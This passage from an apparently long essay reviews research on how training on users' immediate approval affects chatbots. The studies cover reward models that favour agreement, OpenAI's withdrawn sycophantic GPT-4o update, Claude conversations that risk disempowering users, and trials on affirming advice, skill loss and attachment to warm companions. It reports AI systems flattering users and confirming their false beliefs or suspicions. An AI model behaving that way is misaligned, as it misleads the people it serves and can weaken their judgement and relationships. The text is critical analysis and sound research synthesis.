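A real model can write a vast number of replies, many of which mix comfort with challenge. The example also assumes that the reward model captures raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the optimum, whereas actual reward models learn from limited data and developers have limited computing power. The penalty weight of 0.1 is only an illustration. Human feedback still plays a central part in training, but it is only one signal among several. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that companies now often train on text generated from written rules for the model's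 behaviour.

The direction of the change is more dependable than its size. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Under light training, this happens exactly when replies that agree have a higher average reward than replies that correct the user. Under heavier training, a few flattering replies with exceptionally high rewards can make agreement more common even when corrections have a higher average reward, because training weights replies exponentially by reward. A model that already corrects users nearly every time hardly changes.

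To see how often rewards favour agreement, they took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, phrased as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user dispute the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the others.

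On most of these prompts, the reward models favoured correcting the user. But those questions had known answers, and no rater can look up whether the woman's partner loves her, so there is less to counteract a preference for comforting answers. Reassuring her also isn't necessarily sycophancy, because the reassurance may be true.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters may prefer a supportive reply even when they don't share the user's mistaken belief, and that other raters may share it. They expect the problem to be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as happens when a user clicks thumbs-up. They have not tested this.

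### Why later outcomes drop out

None of these formulas has a term for what happens afterwards, so the soothing reply gets the same score whether the woman's partner is exhausted or about to leave. Anderson and colleagues argue that judgements made within a single session give too much weight to quick relief and smooth conversation. Tests that grade one reply at a time also miss harms that build up gradually, such as growing reliance on the system.

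A company that asked users how they were months later would still have to work out which replies had made the difference, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Suppose the woman reports in spring that she regrets how she spent the winter. Her answer reflects about ninety conversations with the chatbot, along with everything her sister told her and her partner did. Her ninety thumbs-ups are much easier to use, because each belongs to a particular reply. Denton and colleagues add that findings about long-term effects usually arrive after developers have built the model, so these findings rarely affect its training.

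Anderson and colleagues point out that companies also have a financial incentive to prolong conversations, because usage-based prices and customer-retention targets reward continued use even when the user would be better off with less. This doesn't show that any company trains its models to bring people back, but the history of recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites, gives the argument some support. According to Denton and colleagues, these programs at first maximised clicks, views and likes. When platforms saw that this often conflicted with users' longer-term interests, they turned to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. That is a poor measure, because people can keep returning to something they no longer enjoy.

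Denton and colleagues at Google use the term "alignment myopia" for focusing on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. They group the research on it by four facets of well-being.

| Facet | What users may gain at once | What may follow from repeated use |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Less mental effort, faster work, help with missing skills | Weaker critical thinking, memory and expertise |
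| Social health | Advice, company, practice at hard conversations | Weaker social skills, less patience with people, withdrawal |
| Affective well-being | Comfort at any hour | Emotional dependence, less tolerance for conflict |
| Identity and agency | Confidence, a place to explore who one is without judgement | Less trust in one's own judgement, loss of purpose at work |

They argue that the immediate gains show up readily in ratings, while the later harms are much harder to see. Their table lists risks drawn from many studies but doesn't estimate how common each one is. They also say that training isn't the only cause and that some benefits last. For instance, people who rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot can feel more confident in the real one.

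### Evidence from ChatGPT and Claude

The clearest case of approval distorting a deployed system's behaviour is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. In its first statement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later post-mortem said that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

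An invented example shows how small a shift in weights this might take. Suppose the challenging reply scores 0.3 higher on the main signal, and the soothing reply scores 0.62 higher on the thumbs-up data. With β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.4 on the thumbs-up data, the challenging reply still has the higher total score, and a model that initially chose each reply half the time would, after training, soothe the woman 37 per cent of the time. Doubling the weight to 0.8 raises that to 88 per cent.

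Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it did well on the standard tests, and none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, a decision the company later called wrong. The model came out on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user ratings are good.

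This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. Because several things changed at once, the assessment can't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data, but it is stronger evidence that user approval can fail as a safeguard.

Sharma and colleagues looked for subtler harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The lead author worked at Anthropic. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm, using Claude models to classify the conversations.

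Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. In some relationship conversations, users asked questions such as "does he love me" and accepted confident verdicts on their partners. The replies often called the partner toxic or manipulative, so a reply can please a user by confirming suspicions as well as by calming them. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

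The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds of harm and across all domains, so the topic alone is unlikely to explain it. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, and these users often expressed regret. But ratings were again above average when users had come to believe something false, so users seem to give lower ratings for harm only when they notice it.

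These results are limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. They may have liked Claude's warmth or thoroughness rather than the part that put them at risk. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer to others, which need not be harmful.

They also tested whether a preference model, the kind of reward model that developers use in training, would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Then they selected replies using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting more strongly for replies the model scored highly barely changed the share that were disempowering. This counts against the idea that a modern preference model simply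 inherits the bias in users' ratings, but it also means this one did little to prevent disempowering replies. The prompts were artificial and the classifier was noisy, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

About 60 per cent of the December conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rates may be higher or lower in later models. The GPT-4o update likewise shows only how one version behaved for a few days in 2025. Neither result shows how today's ChatGPT or Claude would answer the woman.

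### What speaks for immediate approval

Developers have good reasons to rely on immediate approval despite these problems. Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert examples of good replies. Halpern and colleagues point out that people recognise a good answer more reliably than they can describe one in advance. Most raters can tell which of two explanations of compound interest they understood, even though few could write down what makes such an explanation clear. OpenAI still finds thumbs-down clicks useful because they usually mean something went wrong.

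Even Anderson and colleagues accept that training on immediate preference works well where people can see at once whether an answer succeeded, as with working code or a clear explanation. Much of the use of these systems is of this kind. In the December sample, software development alone made up about 40 per cent of conversations and posed very little risk of disempowerment. A company that stopped using immediate preference altogether would make its system worse at much ordinary work to fix a problem concentrated in personal matters.

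Respect for the woman's choice is also a reason to give her the reassurance she wants, since a company that trains its system to withhold it is putting its own view of her good above hers. The relief is also real, and some evenings she may need sleep most. But preference training respects her choice less than it may seem to. The raters who compared the two replies were probably strangers, and if 65 per cent of them liked being soothed, a strongly trained model will soothe her even if she would have sided with the other 35 per cent. If she gives the feedback herself, it reflects what she wanted late in the evening, which may not be what she had planned that morning.

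Respect for users' choices therefore supports letting them say in advance what kind of help they want, at least as much as it supports training on their clicks. Anderson and colleagues propose something close to this, in which the user chooses whether the system should carry out her requests, think a problem through with her or challenge her.

Even in coding, people can see only part of the result immediately. If a student asks for a program and it runs, she and any rater will approve, but neither can tell from the reply whether she could write the next program herself.

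## What agreement and ready-made answers do to judgement and skill

A student who gets working code from a chatbot and a user whose chatbot takes her side in a quarrel both leave the conversation pleased. But they might have learned something from the unpleasant experiences they avoided, such as an hour of error messages or a friend's honest opinion. Researchers have recently begun running randomised trials of both kinds of help, and some followed up with participants days or weeks later.

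### Being agreed with

Whether someone behaved fairly in a dispute can't be looked up, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared language models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average. The Decoder describes one such case, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

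Reddit users can be wrong too, and choosing only posts they had condemned sets the human approval rate at zero. But the models also approved more often than people did on ordinary requests for advice. Across all the material, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of this approval. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set up either to affirm users or not. Those who got the affirming model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25 per cent. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, a reduction of 10 per cent. In the other two experiments, people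 imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. An affirming reply reduced their willingness to make amends by 28 and 21 per cent, perhaps because they had no memories of their own to weigh against the reply.

Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed these effects. The effects were stronger in people who thought the adviser was objective. This is a problem because many people consult a chatbot to get an outside view.

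The people who got affirming replies also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that these participants rated the replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. "Dependence" is a strong word for this evidence, because the researchers asked people about their intentions after one session and did not track whether they came back. The findings on making amends have the same limitation, since someone who feels unwilling to apologise right after the session may still do so a few days later.

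In the imagined disputes, the comparison group read a reply that told them they were in the wrong, so the experiments measured the difference between support and correction. A reply that took no side might have changed people's views very little. In a separate study of 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an affirming model with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, the affirming model had not made people blame the other person more or consider their perspective less. The two teams asked different questions, so both results could be right. Together they suggest that part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found comes from the benefit of an honest reply rather than the harm of a flattering one.

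Suppose the woman with the silent partner tells the chatbot that it is up to him to speak first. Even if a reply that agrees makes her no more stubborn, she loses whatever she would have gained from being asked how the past month has looked to him. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person.

### Three weeks of feeling understood

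A single conversation cannot show what happens to someone who seeks approval night after night, as the woman does. Ibrahim and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 3,075 people in the United States, using versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning, and the neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side. Two experiments also had a challenging version, which questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

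The first three experiments concerned what people want from an adviser and what they get. When 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want for a personal problem, they valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI system, by 0.77 standard deviations (d = 0.77). They also valued recognition of their strengths more from someone close (d = 0.64). But when another 391 people discussed a problem with one of the models, those who got the sycophantic version rated it higher on both kinds of support than those who got the neutral version, though they did not find it more informative.

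In the third experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to, talked to a model instead, and then imagined raising the same problem with that person. After talking to the sycophantic model, they expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). People who have discussed a problem with a chatbot may then be less inclined to discuss it again with someone close to them.

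The fourth experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to a group that only filled in surveys at the beginning and end. People assigned a model had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group |
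|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | Higher by 0.37 points (d = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real social contact, on a 7-point scale | Lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference (d = −0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference (d = −0.08) |
| Intellectual humility (accepting that one may be wrong) | No clear difference (d = 0.01) |
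| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference (d = 0.06) |

These effects are small. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random member of the neutral group is more satisfied than a random member of the sycophantic group with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For d = 0.20 this is about 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. A gap of 0.19 points could also arise if about one person in five dropped by a full point and everyone else stayed the same.

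Even this warrants caution. Satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory measure, and of the four main outcomes named in advance, only the inclination to ask the AI changed clearly. The researchers had also chosen topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect would probably be smaller across everything people ask about. But the study lasted only three weeks, and the models forgot each conversation when it ended, so heavy users of a chatbot that remembers them could be affected more. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter across hundreds of millions of users, which is true if the effects last.

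The most interesting result may be how satisfaction fell behind while time with others did not. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the effect on satisfaction. The researchers' explanation is that people come to compare their friends with an AI that understands them without their having to make an effort. The sycophantic group felt about as well understood by other people as the neutral group did, so their friends had not become worse listeners.

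Throughout the three weeks of this trial, people felt better after conversations with the sycophantic model than after conversations with the neutral or challenging one. But their general mood at the end was no different from that of the other groups, and they were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people than the neutral group was. A hedonist who considered the whole three weeks would therefore have little reason to prefer the sycophantic model.

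Users may still prefer a sycophantic model. In the last experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three models, unlabelled, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic model, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

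Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering users a choice of styles is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. That seems right when people choose straight after three turns with each model, which is close to rating a session, although even then nearly half chose a model other than the sycophantic one. It is less certain when people choose in advance. Nobody asked the participants which model they would want to use for the next three months, and some of the 273 who chose the sycophantic one might have answered differently.

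### Advice that people follow

A chatbot could still do people good if they act on its advice. The largest trial so far suggests that people do act on it but feel no better as a result. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. About 95 per cent of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

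By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, against 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had discussed hobbies, a subject on which GPT-4o also gives a good deal of advice. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Straight after the conversation, the personal-matter group had slightly lower well-being than the control group, by 0.09 on the researchers' combined score. At the follow-up the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

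People who had followed the advice were better off than those who hadn't, but the difference was at least as large in the hobby group. The advice itself may not explain the difference, since people with the energy to act on a suggestion about watercolours probably have the energy for other things as well.

Poor advice is probably not the explanation. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, coaches, counsellors and others used to giving advice to judge replies to 50 Reddit posts from people struggling with self-discipline. The judges, who weren't told who had written each reply, ranked those from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human ones, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. These judgements were predictions, since nobody followed up with the people who had written the posts.

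Two features of the trial by Luettgau and colleagues make its disappointing result hard to interpret. Every participant talked to an AI system, so the trial cannot show whether talking to one is better than talking to nobody. The combined score came from questionnaires such as the PANAS and the WHO-5, along with short screening tests for depression and anxiety, so it is weighted towards how people feel. If the woman took GPT-4o's advice and had the conversation she had been dreading, she might be just as anxious three weeks later but understand her situation far better, and her score would show no benefit. The result is still fairly good evidence against a large improvement in how people feel from a single session.

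Luettgau and colleagues also found that giving the model personal details made people slightly more likely to follow its advice (77.7 against 73.6 per cent) and left them slightly better off at the follow-up than advice without those details. They were still no better off than the hobby group. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied personal details over a longer period. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The model had no background information on the first group, summaries of earlier conversations with the second, and profiles of the third based on a long questionnaire.

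Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the model with each session and found it more competent and useful. Personal details made no clear difference to closeness, regret or self-efficacy (people's belief in their own ability to cope). But the Google DeepMind researchers had designed the study to detect differences of about d = 0.30, and they ended up with fewer people than planned. The study could easily have missed an effect of the size Ibrahim and colleagues found.

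One result does fit with the three-week trial. By the end, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. In two of the groups, people had become less comfortable asking other people than they were at the start, but this didn't happen in the group whose model had the questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model which draws on a file of facts seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, than one that remembers yesterday's conversation. This explanation is a guess. The study also had no group that used no AI, so it can't show whether the conversations made people less comfortable with human advice or whether five days of thinking about difficult relationships would have done so anyway.

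### Having the work done

The evidence on finished answers is more direct, because researchers can take the AI system away and test what people can do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

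People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these last problems, against 74 per cent for those who had worked unaided throughout. They also skipped 20 per cent of them, against 11 per cent. But the comparison was flawed, because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and someone with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and a simple attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

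Liu and colleagues noticed this and ran a second, larger experiment in which everyone took a short test before any help was available. They used that test to decide whom to exclude, and lost similar shares of both groups. They still found a loss of performance with this better design, but it was less than half its original size. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the problems and the others 77 per cent, a gap of about a fifth of a problem out of three (d = −0.20). The evidence that people give up more easily is weaker. The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the others 7 per cent, a difference that could be chance, although the researchers report the same overall pattern in a third experiment on reading comprehension.

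How people used the AI seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the unaided group. The two groups of users had done about equally well on the first test. But they chose how to use the AI, and people who want to finish a survey quickly may both ask for answers and put less effort into the last three problems.

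The skipping may also have been sensible. Participants earned the same amount however many problems they solved, and the researchers had told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. After watching a machine do twelve fractions instantly, a participant may reasonably wonder why she should do three more by hand. This would be a loss of persistence, rather than a fair judgement about fractions, if the attitude spread to work she cares about, but a session of about 15 minutes is too short to show whether it does.

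Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 software developers, who had more reason to learn. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. The developers had at most 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

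InfoQ (2026) reports that the developers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The overall gap (d = 0.74) is much larger than the social effects of sycophancy. A random developer from the unaided half would outscore a random one from the assisted half about 70 per cent of the time. The sample was small, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result (p = 0.010).

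People who had the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could have been due to chance. The saving was small partly because some of them spent so long writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the ways people used the assistant into six patterns.

| How the developer used the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
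|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until it made sense | 24 minutes | 86% |

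Each pattern describes only a few people, and the better developers may have asked better questions. Still, the table suggests that using the assistant was not in itself the problem. Some people had it write the code and learned a great deal, because they then made sure they understood the code. The people who followed the slowest pattern also learned the least. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided developers learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. A developer who pastes each error message into a chat window meets just as many errors but learns less from them, because the assistant resolves them.

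A current model would probably have finished both tasks faster than GPT-4o did, saving more time without giving anyone more practice.

Both teams tested people within the hour, so neither shows how long the difference lasts. Longer studies have had similar results. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and others in which secondary-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse once they had to work without it, although a version set up to tutor them partly prevented this. Denton and colleagues mention a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise.

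### Whether the lost skill matters

These effects on judgement and skill are not in themselves a loss of well-being. Being slow at fractions does not make anyone's life go badly, and everyone who lives well lacks most skills.

Competence matters in practice because people need it later. The developers who used the assistant did worst at finding errors, the skill they would need to check AI-written code. Suppose that doing a job by hand takes a developer an extra hour tonight, but what she learns saves her ten minutes every time the program breaks. She saves time overall if it breaks more than six times. But if she is present-biased and gives later effects a weight of 0.6, she will do the job by hand only if she expects more than ten breakages. If she expects between six and ten, she will take the finished answer and be worse off by her own standards. A hedonist can accept this argument, since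 it concerns only how much trouble the developer will have and when.

Eudaimonic theorists have a further reason, which would apply even if the assistant never failed and was always available. They hold that competence is part of living well and that nobody can exercise it for someone else. On this view, a person who gets everything she asks for from a perfect assistant but has become good at nothing is missing something, even if she doesn't mind. A strict hedonist will reply that she lacks nothing if she truly doesn't mind.

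But even an Aristotelian doesn't need people to be good at everything, and they have limited time to practise. This gives defenders of offloading (handing mental work to a tool) their best reply. A nurse who lets a chatbot write her letters to the insurance company and spends the time singing in a choir loses some practice at writing letters, but she gains practice at something she loves and is probably flourishing more. A system that made her write the letters herself for the sake of her growth would hinder that growth by taking time from her singing. Denton and colleagues allow that offloading can in principle free people's attention for more creative work.

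The reply is partly right, but it assumes that people put the effort they save into something better. None of these experiments measured what people did with that effort, and in the trial with the Python library they saved hardly any. Employers may also take the gain for themselves, for instance by giving the nurse twice as many letters, so that she has no extra time for her choir. Denton and colleagues warn that once AI speeds up work, expectations of speed and volume can rise until people can't do without the tool and are more tired than before.

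It also assumes that people know what they are giving up. Denton and colleagues point out that someone who uses AI to cover a gap in her skills can get a false sense of competence. The student whose program runs might honestly report on a questionnaire that she feels more capable than she did last month. If the company that made her chatbot measured competence by asking users how capable they felt, finished answers would appear to be good for users. Liu and colleagues could see the loss only because they took the tool away.

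An AI system can't tell from a simple request for code whether it comes from a student who wants to pass a programming course or a biologist who may want only a chart for Monday. The finished program is the better answer for the biologist on almost any theory of well-being, but it may be the worse one for the student, even though she may be just as grateful for it.

The case for offloading is weakest when the person cares about the work itself. If the woman lets a chatbot decide what her partner's silence means and how to respond, it is hard to say what she is saving her effort for, because the relationship is one of the things she would save it for. She would also lose practice at judging what matters to her, and she needs that judgement to decide what else to hand over. The chatbot could still do many tasks for her, such as finding an evening when they are both free or looking up what a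 couples' counsellor charges, and leave her to work out what she wants to say.

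## What companionship does to mood, attachment and loneliness

People who regularly ask a chatbot for advice may come to value its company just as much. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third said they had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day. They mostly used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, not apps built for companionship.

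Much of the benefit of company is the feeling itself. If talking to a chatbot makes someone less lonely tonight, a hedonist counts that as an immediate gain. Whether the person is better off a year later depends on how long the feeling lasts and whom they would otherwise have talked to.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The adults in that survey then took part in a trial of how a chatbot's warmth affects people over time. Kirk and colleagues call a model relationship-seeking if it shows a personality, jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have lived through things, confides in the user and seems to care about them. They varied these traits with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is a fixed list that researchers add to them. The researchers multiplied theirs by a number λ, set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and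 added the result in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Positive values made the model warmer and negative values made it colder.

They randomly assigned each person one of these five strengths. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional and personal topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. People talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91 per cent reached the last session. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. Differences are in points on a scale from 0 to 100, except in the last two rows.

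| Outcome | Warm models compared with cold ones | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher | The advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the model was | No clear difference (0.2) | The difference stayed about the same |
| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 points higher | The advantage shrank |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | It rose in every group, and faster with warmer models |
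| Feeling understood by and connected to the AI | 10.3 points higher | It fell in every group, and faster with warmer models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Measured only at the start and end |
| Emotional health | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) | Measured only at the start and end |
| Social health | No clear difference (0.04 standard deviations) | Measured only at the start and end |

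The mood gain of 2.53 points is small, and it faded. Mood after conversations with a warm model fell by 0.12 points per session, while the decline with a cold model (0.04) was too small to distinguish from zero. If both changes were steady, the warm models' advantage shrank from about 3.3 points in the first session to about 1.8 in the twentieth. Warm models were still slightly better for mood at the end, so a hedonist could prefer them if nothing else changed.

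Slightly more than half of the fall in the warm models' engagement lead came from rising ratings for the cold models, so boredom with the warm ones can't fully explain it. Ratings rose by 0.19 points per session for the cold models and fell by 0.17 for the warm ones. After a month, people still found the warm models more engaging. A company that relied on ratings from the first conversation would have correctly identified the warm models as more engaging but overestimated their lead nearly threefold.

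People found the model most engaging, and became most attached to it, at about λ = 0.5. The warmest setting put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, so commercial systems were already fairly close to the most appealing level.

None of this improved people's health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being into one score for emotional health and one for social health. For emotional health, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between warm and cold models ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average effect. However, everyone in the trial talked to an AI system, so warm and cold models could have been equally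 good or equally bad for people.

To measure the effect of the month of conversations, the researchers ran a second study with 1,506 different people from the same pool, who had a single session and returned about a month later. In the four-week trial, people who discussed their feelings and personal problems ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one session, while the policy group's was better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful.

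This is only suggestive, because nobody randomly assigned people to one study or the other. People who agree to twenty conversations may differ from people who agree to one, and any daily task may do some people good. It also seems somewhat unlikely that arguing with a chatbot about government policy reliably makes people feel better.

### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues tested whether wanting can separate from liking with chatbots, as it does with drugs. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model, and wanting by how sad people were that the week's conversations had ended. They estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

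| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23 per cent who wanted the model more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. Wanting rose for 68 per cent of people and liking fell for 41 per cent, so even if the two changes were unrelated, about 28 per cent (0.68 × 0.41) would fall into this group. The actual share is lower because wanting and liking tended to move together.

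The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues report it as the number needed to harm, which is how many people must get the riskier treatment for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with a warm model − risk with a cold model)

For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25 per cent of people with a warm model showed it, against about 21 per cent with a cold one. The evidence for this difference is moderate (p = 0.025, one-sided). The evidence is stronger when people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model, as users of companion apps presumably do, are compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one. In that comparison, one more person showed the pattern for every 11 (p = 0.002).

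"Dependency" is still a strong word for this. People can be sad that something is over without having been unable to stop, as often happens when they finish a good novel. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose their model for good. The classification also counts any rise or fall, however small.

Other results support the same conclusion, though. A month with a warm model made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, while a single conversation with one had no clear effect a month later. At the end, the researchers told people that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the model, which took time and earned them nothing. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44 per cent said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it once. But warm models did not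 get more goodbyes than cold ones on average. The coldest model got surprisingly many, and about one in six people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards.

Sadness at parting isn't a bad sign in itself. In a good marriage, excitement fades while attachment grows, and people don't usually call that dependency. Kirk and colleagues see attachment to AI as different because it grew while people felt less and less understood and their health did not improve. A eudaimonic theorist would probably share this concern, because a relationship that matters more to someone as she gets less from it is not the kind of close relationship that is part of living well.

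### Relief within fifteen minutes

The best evidence that AI companionship benefits people comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to spend fifteen minutes in one of several ways, including talking to a chatbot, and measured their loneliness before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3 instructed to be friendly and talkative. Some people were told they would talk to a human but got the chatbot, and the table includes only those in this group who believed it.

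| Fifteen minutes spent | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a person did, by 6.8 points against 7.1, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. The person was a stranger doing a paid online task. Sitting alone with nothing to do made people lonelier, so almost any activity would seem helpful by comparison. YouTube is a fairer comparison, and the 3.1-point drop there could have been due to chance.

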